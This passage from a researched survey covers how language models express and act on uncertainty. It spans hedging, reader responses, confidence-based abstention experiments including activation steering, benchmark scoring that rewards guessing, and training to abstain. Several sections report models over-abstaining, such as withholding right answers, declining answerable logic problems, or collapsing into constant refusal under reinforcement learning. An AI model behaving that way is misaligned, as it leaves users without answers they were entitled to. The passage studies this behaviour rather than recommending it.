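Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5, and most of them did sound certain almost regardless of agreement. The best of several simple prompts raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. But a model that hedged every claim equally, at a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75 because it would be off by only 0.25 on average. A high score is therefore weak evidence that hedges are informative. The correlation between average decisiveness and average agreement across datasets is more telling, and it was not statistically significant for 14 of the 16 models.

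Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges consistently, even if the meanings differ from those people give them. They calculated the average agreement for sentences containing each hedge, then used it to predict agreement on new questions. The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on questions from the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets.

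Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the expressions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when "no hedge" was excluded. A reader can learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from which words it uses.

Training can make a model's hedges match the agreement among its sampled answers more closely. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes a model on its own answers, with hedges added according to how well those answers agree. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to state a numerical confidence for each sentence that matches the agreement among its samples, then uses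 a second model to turn the numbers into hedges. On a revised version of the *MetaFaith* score, this method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging. But an error that a model repeats consistently and states with certainty still gets a perfect score, so these hedges do not flag it.

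### How readers respond to expressed doubt

Poelitz and colleagues also showed recorded turns from their puzzle to 210 people in Britain, who decided whether to accept each of the model's choices. Only 36% of the choices were right. One group saw the model's original message, and a second saw the same message with a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more groups saw the description plus hedges. For one, the researchers hedged about half of the choices they knew to be wrong. For the other, a hedge appeared when the model's stated probabilities had an entropy above 1.34 nats. A fifth group saw the original message and the board. The table gives acceptance rates as choices accepted per 100.

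| What participants saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 28 | 50 |
| Description | 28 | 37 |
| Description, hedges on known errors | 27 | 23 |
| Description, hedges from the model's entropy | 22 | 32 |
| Original message and the board | 23 | 19 |

Well-placed hedges removed 14 wrong choices and about one or two right ones. The model's own hedges removed 4 or 5 wrong choices and 7 right ones. If participants had rejected the same number of extra choices at random, they would have accepted about 23 right and 30 wrong, so these hedges did no better than chance. Results with these hedges did not differ significantly from results with the description alone. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on these turns, so the hedges conveyed almost no information. Participants still heeded them, and when a hedge fell on a right choice, acceptance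 dropped from 87% to 49%.

Flagging an answer can be better than refusing because the reader may have information the system lacks or be able to check the answer. In the first section's example, the gate withheld 40 answers, of which 18 were right and 22 wrong. If the system flagged them instead and readers could easily check each one, they could recover all 18. But if readers responded to the flags as Poelitz and colleagues' participants did to the model's own hedges, they would accept 49% of the flagged right answers and 41% of the flagged wrong ones, or about 9 of each. That is no better than refusing if accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, and worse if it does more harm.

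Short experiments show that readers can take hedges seriously without being able to tell which ones to heed. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. This problem differs from the usual objection to flags, which is that readers learn to ignore them when a system hedges constantly.

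The objection is more plausible over a longer period. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people adjust how they read an AI system's confidence signals through repeated experience, changing both their general trust and how much weight they give to the signal. If hedged answers turn out right as often as unhedged ones, the same learning should lead readers to disregard hedges, though the experiment did not measure this. A gate that hedges only below a well-chosen threshold would avoid the problem. So far, many models hedge too little. In the puzzle, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged on fewer than 1% of turns, and even GPT-5, which asked the most questions, asked them on only 17% of turns when it saw the pieces as images.

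## A Google DeepMind test of whether models act on their own confidence

In most of the systems described so far, a program outside the model computes a score and applies the threshold. A developer can instead let the model choose whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested what that choice depends on. They wanted to know whether models already apply something like a threshold to their own confidence.

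The researchers divide the choice between answering and abstaining into two stages. The model first forms an answer and a level of confidence in it, and a policy then compares that confidence with a threshold. Separating the stages helps explain why a model abstains often. It may have low confidence in its answers, or its threshold may be high.

### Four versions of the same quiz

The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions. The researchers gave each question four options: the right answer, a similar wrong one, a less similar one and an unrelated one. For a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate". GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each faced 1,000 questions, in up to four phases:

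1. The model chooses among the four options and cannot decline.
2. A fifth option lets it abstain.
3. The fifth option remains, and the researchers alter the model's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence. They did this only with Gemma, on 500 of the questions, because it requires access to the model's internals.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a stated percentage.

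The main measure of confidence is the probability the model gave to its chosen option in phase 1. The raw probabilities were far too high, so the researchers divided the models' raw scores by a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions. For GPT-4o this temperature was 4.1, which turns a raw probability of 97%, with 1% on each of the other options, into about 50%.

The researchers used confidence from phase 1 because the option to abstain changes the probabilities. In phase 4, GPT-4o's confidence measured in the same run had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, while the stated threshold had a correlation of only 0.11. The instruction had already changed that confidence, so this measurement could not show how the model combined its confidence with the threshold.

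### Abstaining without a stated threshold

The phase 2 prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question did have a correct option, so a model that abstained gave up a chance of being right. The table gives answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Phase 1: right / wrong | Phase 2: right / wrong / withheld | Same number withheld at random: right / wrong |
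|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 / 36.3 | 30.0 / 13.4 / 56.6 | 27.6 / 15.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 / 44.9 | 41.6 / 31.2 / 27.2 | 40.1 / 32.7 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 / 32.3 | 13.8 / 4.2 / 82.0 | 12.2 / 5.8 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 / 34.2 | 40.1 / 16.1 / 43.8 | 37.0 / 19.2 |

GPT-4o gave 22.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but random withholding would have removed 20.5 of them. Only 2.4 came from choosing which questions to skip. That is about three times the variation expected from luck, so the selection is real but weak. GPT-4o also gave 33.7 fewer right answers, so it lost about three right answers for every two wrong ones it avoided. (The comparison is approximate because models sometimes changed their preferred answer in phase 2. GPT-4o kept the same favourite among the four options 82% of the time.)

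Under the rule from the first section, GPT-4o's abstentions are worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake is between about 1.5 and 2.2 times the reward for a right answer. If the penalty is smaller than that, the model should answer every question, and if it is larger, the model should answer none.

An external threshold on GPT-4o's confidence could have done better than the model's own choices about when to answer. GPT-4o's calibrated token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.746 for correctness. (This figure is from the supplement. The main text gives 0.90, but a later test found 0.742.) Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for semantic entropy, a threshold on these probabilities at the same coverage would release about 36 right and 8 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-4o's own choices released 30 right and 13 wrong answers.

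To find the threshold implied by these choices, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the abstentions. Leaving out the other factors they controlled for, it has the form

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T)/τ)),

where C is the confidence from phase 1, T is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and τ is the policy temperature. The policy temperature measures how gradual the change from abstaining to answering is, and has nothing to do with the sampling temperature. A strict gate has a τ close to 0.

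For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and τ about 20 percentage points. The curve predicts that the model abstains 27% of the time at 97% confidence and answers 27% of the time at 57% confidence. This gradual change helps explain the weak selection. A 77% threshold would suit a scoring rule where a mistake loses about 3.3 times as many points as a right answer earns, but under that rule GPT-4o's actual choices lose about 15 points per 100 questions.

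The 77% is uncertain because the published coefficients for a curve based on confidence alone give 56%, although 77% better matches how often GPT-4o abstained. The implied thresholds were 74% for DeepSeek, 67.5% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that already abstain fairly often.

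GPT-4o might have abstained because a question looked hard or obscure, without using its own confidence. To test this, the researchers compared confidence with three other predictors: how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and the question's general meaning. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of them. It still explained only a small part of the behaviour, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means predicting no better than the overall abstention rate would and 1 means predicting perfectly.

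An implied threshold also depends on the prompt. In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the first study's lead author, Kumaran, showed models their own earlier answers and asked the models whether to give those answers to the user. GPT-4o withheld 72.2% of its answers when the prompt included the warning and 34.6% when it did not.

GPT-4o was better at choosing which answers to withhold in this review than it had been with the fifth option. With the warning, it released 22.2 right and 5.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 17.7 right and 10.1 wrong if the same number were withheld at random. Without the warning, it released 45.7 right and 19.7 wrong, compared with 41.7 and 23.7 at random. It may have done better because it was judging a finished answer instead of choosing among five options.

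### Changing confidence from the inside

Because a correlation between confidence and abstention does not show that one causes the other, Kumaran and colleagues tried in phase 3 to change Gemma's confidence directly, using activation steering. They averaged the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and separately over 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which the researchers added to or subtracted from the activations in one layer while Gemma answered new questions.

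Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. Steering it most strongly towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it most strongly towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

Steering greatly changed how many questions Gemma answered but had little effect on how well it chose which ones to answer. Per 100 questions, it gave about 50 right and 43 wrong answers when steered most strongly toward high confidence, and 20 right and 14 wrong when steered most strongly toward low confidence. Randomly withholding answers from the first set until 34 remained would have left 18 right and 16 wrong.

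The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate steps. They measured two:

- Confidence is how far steering moved probability from the abstention option to the best answer.
- Policy is how far steering changed the chance of abstaining at a given level of confidence in the best answer.

They attributed 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to policy, and concluded that steering acts mainly on the first stage. The percentages are rough. A direct effect outside both routes equaled another 39% of the total, and the three shares sum to 132% because effects are not additive in a logistic model.

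The confidence measure is also very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. Gemma ran at temperature 0, so it abstained whenever the abstention option had the highest probability. The confidence measure is how much steering changed the gap between that probability and the most likely answer's. Together with the gap before steering, this change determines whether Gemma abstains, so the analysis was almost bound to attribute a large share of the effect to confidence. The steering direction has a similar problem, because the researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how likely Gemma was to abstain.

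Kumaran avoided the second problem in a test on Gemma 4 31B by taking the steering directions from activations recorded just after the model had answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. One direction separated high from low verbal confidence, and the other high from low token probability. Kumaran removed the overlap between them and tested each on 200 new questions, and both changed how often the model abstained. Lowering verbal confidence had a clear effect, while raising it had a smaller one, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. This is better evidence that a model's internal confidence affects its choice.

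### Telling the model where the threshold is

In phase 4, the prompt told the model to estimate silently the chance that its answer was right and to answer only if this was above a stated percentage. Kumaran and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. For each level of confidence, they calculated the stated threshold at which the model would abstain half the time:

tipping point = scale × confidence + shift.

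If a model followed the instruction exactly and its own estimate matched the calibrated confidence, the scale would be 1 and the shift 0. At 80% confidence, its tipping point would be 80.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | Tipping point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76 |
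| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67 |

GPT-4o's scale of 1.80 means each extra point of confidence raises its tipping point by 1.8 points. Its large negative shift makes it cautious overall. When it is 80% confident and is told to answer above 70%, it should answer, but the fitted curve predicts it will abstain about two-thirds of the time.

The published tipping points omit a term for question difficulty, so they apply to questions that GPT-4o never got right in the 20 runs. At average difficulty, the tipping points for GPT-4o and Qwen barely change, but Gemma's rises to about 62 and DeepSeek's to about 96. DeepSeek's apparently near-perfect compliance with the threshold therefore does not hold for a typical question. At 80% confidence, it would still answer about half the time when told to answer only if it is at least 96% confident.

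The mismatch may lie partly in the measure of confidence. The prompt asked for the model's own estimate, but the researchers compared its behaviour with calibrated token probabilities. A model that followed the instruction perfectly using a poor estimate would appear not to follow it by this measure. The result is equally unreliable for a user either way, since each 10-point increase in the stated threshold raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about 1.1 points.

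The original prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on about 34% above that. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time with 13 of them, and the researchers used the one with which it abstained every time. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but it overstates how well Gemma would respond to an ordinary request. A developer who relies on a stated threshold would have to test the exact wording on the model in use.

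### Why stated confidence predicts abstention

After phase 1, the researchers also showed each model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This verbal confidence was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers, but about as good at predicting which models would abstain and when.

| Model | AUROC for correctness: verbal / token probability | Pseudo-R² for phase 2 abstention: verbal / token probability / both |
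|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.546 / 0.746 | 0.148 / 0.153 / 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 / 0.631 | 0.175 / 0.143 / 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 / 0.681 | 0.147 / 0.191 / 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 / 0.703 | 0.125 / 0.121 / 0.155 |

The pseudo-R² figures include the controls for difficulty, Wikipedia matches and meaning. In every model, the two kinds of confidence together predicted abstention better than either alone, so each adds information that the other lacks.

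Kumaran argues that verbal confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer, and only partly the chance that the answer is right. In the follow-up, GPT-4o's ratings from 0 to 100 predicted whether it later withheld the answer (AUROC 0.84) better than whether the answer was correct (0.61). Across eight models and 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the AUROC of verbal ratings was on average 0.16 higher for abstention than for correctness. For token probabilities in models that answered without reasoning first, the average difference was 0.015.

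This gap could arise if verbal confidence were simply a poor estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, its ratings would predict abstention perfectly, however badly they predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49).

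Kumaran takes this as evidence of a separate component tied to the decision, but a shared mistake could also explain it. If the model misjudges an answer in the same way when rating it and when deciding whether to give it, the mistake will predict abstention but not correctness. The analysis cannot distinguish such a mistake from a readiness to commit.

Gemma 4's activations support the idea that the confidence rating and the decision whether to abstain have a common source. A simple classifier used activations from just after the model had answered, before any mention of abstaining. It predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

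On either explanation, a gate that uses verbal confidence will tend to withhold the answers the model would have withheld anyway, so it is a poor independent check on the model's judgement. Token probabilities are better for models that answer directly, if the developer can see them.

### Newer models and other kinds of answer

The four models in the first study are well behind the current leaders. Kumaran included newer ones that reason before answering, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-oss-120B. The tests included MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that the models answered in their own words. Kumaran reports how often each model withheld right and wrong answers, which gives these results per 100 questions:

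| Model and questions | Before: right / wrong | After: right / wrong | Withheld at random: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimpleQA with four options | 91.1 / 8.9 | 84.2 / 6.3 | 82.4 / 8.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B, MMLU-Pro | 86.1 / 13.9 | 83.3 / 9.8 | 80.2 / 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 31.8 / 68.2 | 29.5 / 52.7 | 26.1 / 56.1 |

The newer models withhold fewer right answers than GPT-4o did, mainly because they abstain much less. On Humanity's Last Exam, more than two-thirds of Gemini's answers were wrong, but it withheld only 18% of all its answers, even though the prompt again urged caution. A system that relies on Gemini to decide when to abstain would therefore need substantial extra checks on questions this hard.

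Token probabilities are also less useful in reasoning models. Such a model has usually reached its answer during its reasoning, so when it writes the final answer, the probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Verbal confidence was better than token probability at identifying right answers in four of the seven comparisons that had both measures.

Neither study measured agreement among repeated answers, but in the four-option format agreement is closely related to the probability the model assigns to each option. The answer is a single token, so an option's raw probability is also the share of repeated draws at temperature 1 that would return it.

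The relationship does not hold when a model reasons first or answers in sentences. Two runs may then follow different reasoning to different answers, each with a final token probability near 1. Repeated sampling can reveal this disagreement, but the model decides whether to abstain within a single run. These experiments leave open whether a model abstains more often on questions where its separate runs disagree.

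## Telling or training a model to abstain when unsure

In the Google DeepMind study, models abstained often but were poor at choosing which questions to skip. A developer can try to improve this by stating in the prompt how sure the model must be before it answers, or by training it to decline when unsure. Either method can make a model abstain far more often without making it much better at choosing which questions to skip.

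### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep inventing facts partly because of this scoring. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a random date has about a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while abstaining always scores 0. A model that abstains when unsure therefore ranks below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, so they end up favoring models that guess.

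The paper traces the gaps in a model's knowledge to its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model at this stage will invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Such errors are often confabulations. For example, when asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it.

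Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how scoring by accuracy alone can distort a comparison. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 20.6 right and 76.8 wrong answers per 100 questions, while GPT-5-mini gave 16.0 right and 20.8 wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if right answers earn a point and wrong answers lose one, it scores −56 and GPT-5-mini scores −5. GPT-5-mini got 21.8 right when the prompt forbade abstaining, so its lower accuracy was not due to a lack of knowledge.

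### Stating the penalty

The proposed remedy is to put the penalty rule from the first section in the prompt, so that each question includes a confidence target t and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t). The 2026 version usually gives credit for abstaining instead, with 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original penalties.

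Stating the target lets a model adjust its caution to the penalty, so it could do well at every penalty level. Without that information, it has to use one level of caution throughout. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because specialised hallucination tests rarely influence the main leaderboards.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might learn to be careful only when the prompt mentions a penalty. The scoring also ignores hedges and treats all errors on a question as equally bad.

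The argument also does not establish how much guessing the benchmarks cause. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions with no stated penalty for wrong answers, so a developer can build a cautious model despite the leaderboards. The remedy can improve decisions only if models can follow the rule they are given.

### A stated rule compared with a two-answer gate

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. They also built a simple agreement gate, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. The table shows the published scores converted to answers per 100 questions, for prompts that didn't mention a penalty.

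| Model | No gate: right / wrong | Two-answer gate: right / wrong | Same number withheld at random: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 | 61 / 9 | 50 / 20 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 | 42 / 14 | 30 / 26 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 | 36 / 15 | 26 / 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 | 34 / 20 | 30 / 24 |

For GPT-5, the gate removed 30 wrong answers and only 7 right ones, a very good result for one extra answer and a comparison. But a quarter of the answers that passed were wrong, and for Claude Opus 4.5 more than a third were. In those cases, either both answers made the same false claim or the model judged them consistent when they were not.

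The same experiment shows how the gate compares with stating the rule. These are points per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses 1 point:

| Model | Neither | Rule stated | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped every model and adds almost no overhead. The gate did much better than stating the rule on two models and about as well on the other two. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the gate, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

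Kalai and colleagues also report that their method improves plain accuracy when the prompt states that errors carry no penalty. That gain comes from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether smaller open models follow the rule. The main set was 12 checkpoints (saved versions) from three training stages of four models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, both sets of short factual questions.

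The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording to state the threshold and the credit for abstaining. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which each released model abstained.

| Model | Rule alone, t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | Rule plus reply line, t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 / 70 / 68 | 97 / 97 / 98 |
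| Tulu 3 8B | 8 / 4 / 3 | 82 / 76 / 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 / 6 / 5 | 95 / 94 / 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12 / 10 / 8 | 92 / 93 / 94 |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 24 / 20 / 19 | 93 / 91 / 92 |

The reply line raised abstention at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have raised abstention, but it had almost no effect with the line and slightly lowered abstention without it. Someone who tested only t = 0.9 with the line might conclude that the model declined 92% of questions because the threshold was strict, even though it declined about as many at t = 0.5.

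To see how much this worsens results, Moon compared the models' decisions with those made by applying an external threshold to each model's P(True) for its own answer. This score was calibrated on questions with known answers. If the models never abstained, they would give about 47 right and 53 wrong answers per 100 questions. The table is calculated from the published coverage and scores, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

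| Threshold | Model decides, with reply line: right / wrong | Outside threshold: right / wrong | Points per 100 questions: model / outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 / 1 | 32 / 14 | 5 / 18 |
| 0.75 | 8 / 1 | 14 / 3 | 3 / 5 |
| 0.9 | 7 / 1 | 4 / 0.3 | −5 / 1 |

The few answers that the models released were mostly right, so the models did not choose at random which answers to release. But at t = 0.5 they withheld about 26 right answers that the outside threshold would have released, and at t = 0.9 they kept answering when their confidence was too low. The difference at t = 0.75 could be due to chance.

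The outside threshold had an advantage because it was calibrated on the same kind of questions as the test questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the model answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had answered none.

A model that abstains often may still be following instructions if it has very little confidence in its answers, so Moon checked individual questions. If a model's confidence in an answer stays the same, raising the threshold can turn an answer into an abstention but never the reverse. With the rule alone, decisions broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst checkpoint. With the reply line, violations were rare because the models declined nearly everything. On 483 of 500 questions, OLMo 3's decisions were consistent with less than 50% confidence in its answer. Its answers to those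 questions were right 32% of the time, so the low confidence was reasonable on average, but the model failed to pick out the questions it knew.

Moon also ran a test in which models didn't have to estimate their own confidence. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. Although these two could partly apply a threshold to a stated probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 with the reply line increased their abstention on real questions by only about 3 percentage points.

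Other changes of wording also affected the abstention rate more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that allowed the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%.

These results cover open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and short factual questions. Like GPT-4o in the previous section, the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested do respond to a stated threshold, though imprecisely. A developer should therefore test several thresholds and count right and wrong answers at each, because the abstention rate at one threshold is not very informative.

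### When an extra option causes abstention

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found a similar effect from adding a single option. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer.

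| Average per 100 problems | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false only | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| "Unknown" added | 60 | 6 | 34 |
| Same number withheld at random | 52 | 14 | 34 |

Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had skipped, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that models are partly imitating the form of abstention when they could answer.

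The abstentions still seem to have been useful. They removed about 15 wrong answers and 20 right ones, which is clearly better than random withholding and worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The prompts also pose different tasks. In a logic problem, "Unknown" can mean that the premises do not settle the matter, and offering only "True" and "False" implies that they do. Models that answered "Unknown" may therefore have been making a logical error instead of expressing doubt. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, which do not have this ambiguity, the extra option had little effect.

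Repeating the question would not reveal most of these unnecessary abstentions. When Ling and colleagues reran the problems on which a model had abstained, it abstained all three times on 66% of them, so a coherence measure would record perfect agreement on those problems.

### Training on semantic entropy

Training can build the decision to abstain into the model, so the system does not need to sample repeatedly for every user. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, used disagreement among samples to decide which questions a model should learn to decline:

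1. Llama 3 8B gives one answer at temperature 0.1 and ten more at temperature 1.
2. The program computes the semantic entropy of the ten.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, the training target is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the target is the model's own first answer.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on these targets.

The targets need no reference answers, but they also teach the model to keep its consistent errors, which have zero entropy.

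The researchers used 2,000 training questions from each of four datasets. They tried nine thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 nats and kept the one that did best on held-out questions, which did require reference answers. For a model that gives R right and W wrong answers to N questions, their measure is

AED = √[(W² + (N − R)²) / (2N²)].

This "accuracy-engagement distance" is 0 for a perfect model and 0.71 for one that always abstains. For a model that answers everything, it equals the error rate. The table gives averages on new questions from the training datasets.

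| Model | Sentence answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.380 | 0.467 |
| Trained on semantic entropy | 0.364 | 0.428 |
| Trained to decline questions it got wrong | 0.399 | 0.469 |
| Trained on entropy that ignores meaning | 0.521 | 0.438 |

The paper describes its best result as a 30.1% reduction in hallucination rates. That percentage is the difference between its distance score of 0.364 and the 0.521 of a rival method, which did much worse than the original model. Compared with the original model, the distance fell by only 4% for sentence answers and 8% for short ones.

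Different mixtures of right and wrong answers can also produce the same distance, so it can't be read as an error rate. On TriviaQA with sentence answers, training lowered the distance from 0.202 to 0.187. If the original model answered everything, it gave about 80 right and 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. The new distance fits 76 right and 10 wrong, which would be a good trade, but it also fits 78 right and 15 wrong.

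The measure can reward even random abstention when a model is usually wrong. On short answers to SQuAD questions, training with semantic entropy improved the score from 0.708 to 0.593. Withholding a random half of the original model's answers would have improved it to about 0.654, nearly half of the same gain.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

Tjandra and colleagues fixed the level of caution during training. Moon used 2,276 trivia questions to try to train OLMo 3 7B to follow whatever confidence threshold the prompt stated. At the two thresholds used in training, 0.5 and 0.9, the model learned to answer only when its calibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold.

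The model did not learn the general rule. Coverage was 31% at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where the model should have answered more. At 0.75 it was 1%, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised it to more than 90%. A second version, trained at four thresholds, answered less as the threshold rose and scored above zero at two thresholds it had not seen, 0.4 and 0.6, but the request for brevity still undid its tendency to abstain. Results were better on Qwen2.5-7B, where training at two thresholds turned a loss of about 5 points per 100 questions at 0.75 into a gain of about 9.

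Reinforcement learning can also train a model to abstain. The model tries many replies and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward, rather than copying target answers. The obvious reward is the stated score, with a penalty for errors, but this can teach the model never to answer. Suppose a model gets 47% of questions right, gaining 1 point for each correct answer and losing 3 for each mistake. Answering everything earns −1.12 points per question on average, so never answering is a large and easy improvement. Many methods learn by comparing several replies to the same question. Once every reply is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. Moon cites 2026 work by Che and colleagues in which training can collapse into constant abstention.

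Moon also describes two attempts from 2025 to use reinforcement learning to make one model follow different penalties. Wu and colleagues found that decisions remained insensitive to the threshold in the prompt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li found that a single model responded only weakly to the stated penalty, but that separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an outside threshold when penalties were high. If the penalty for errors in a product is known and stable, training for that one penalty may therefore be the better choice.

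A reward can also favour honest confidence. Suppose the model states a probability q along with its answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that result. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model gains by stating its true chance of being right, and also by raising that chance. A separate program can then apply any threshold to q. The training by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, described earlier, rewarded confidence that matched the agreement among samples. A reward based on correctness also penalises confidence in wrong answers that the samples agree on.

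### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

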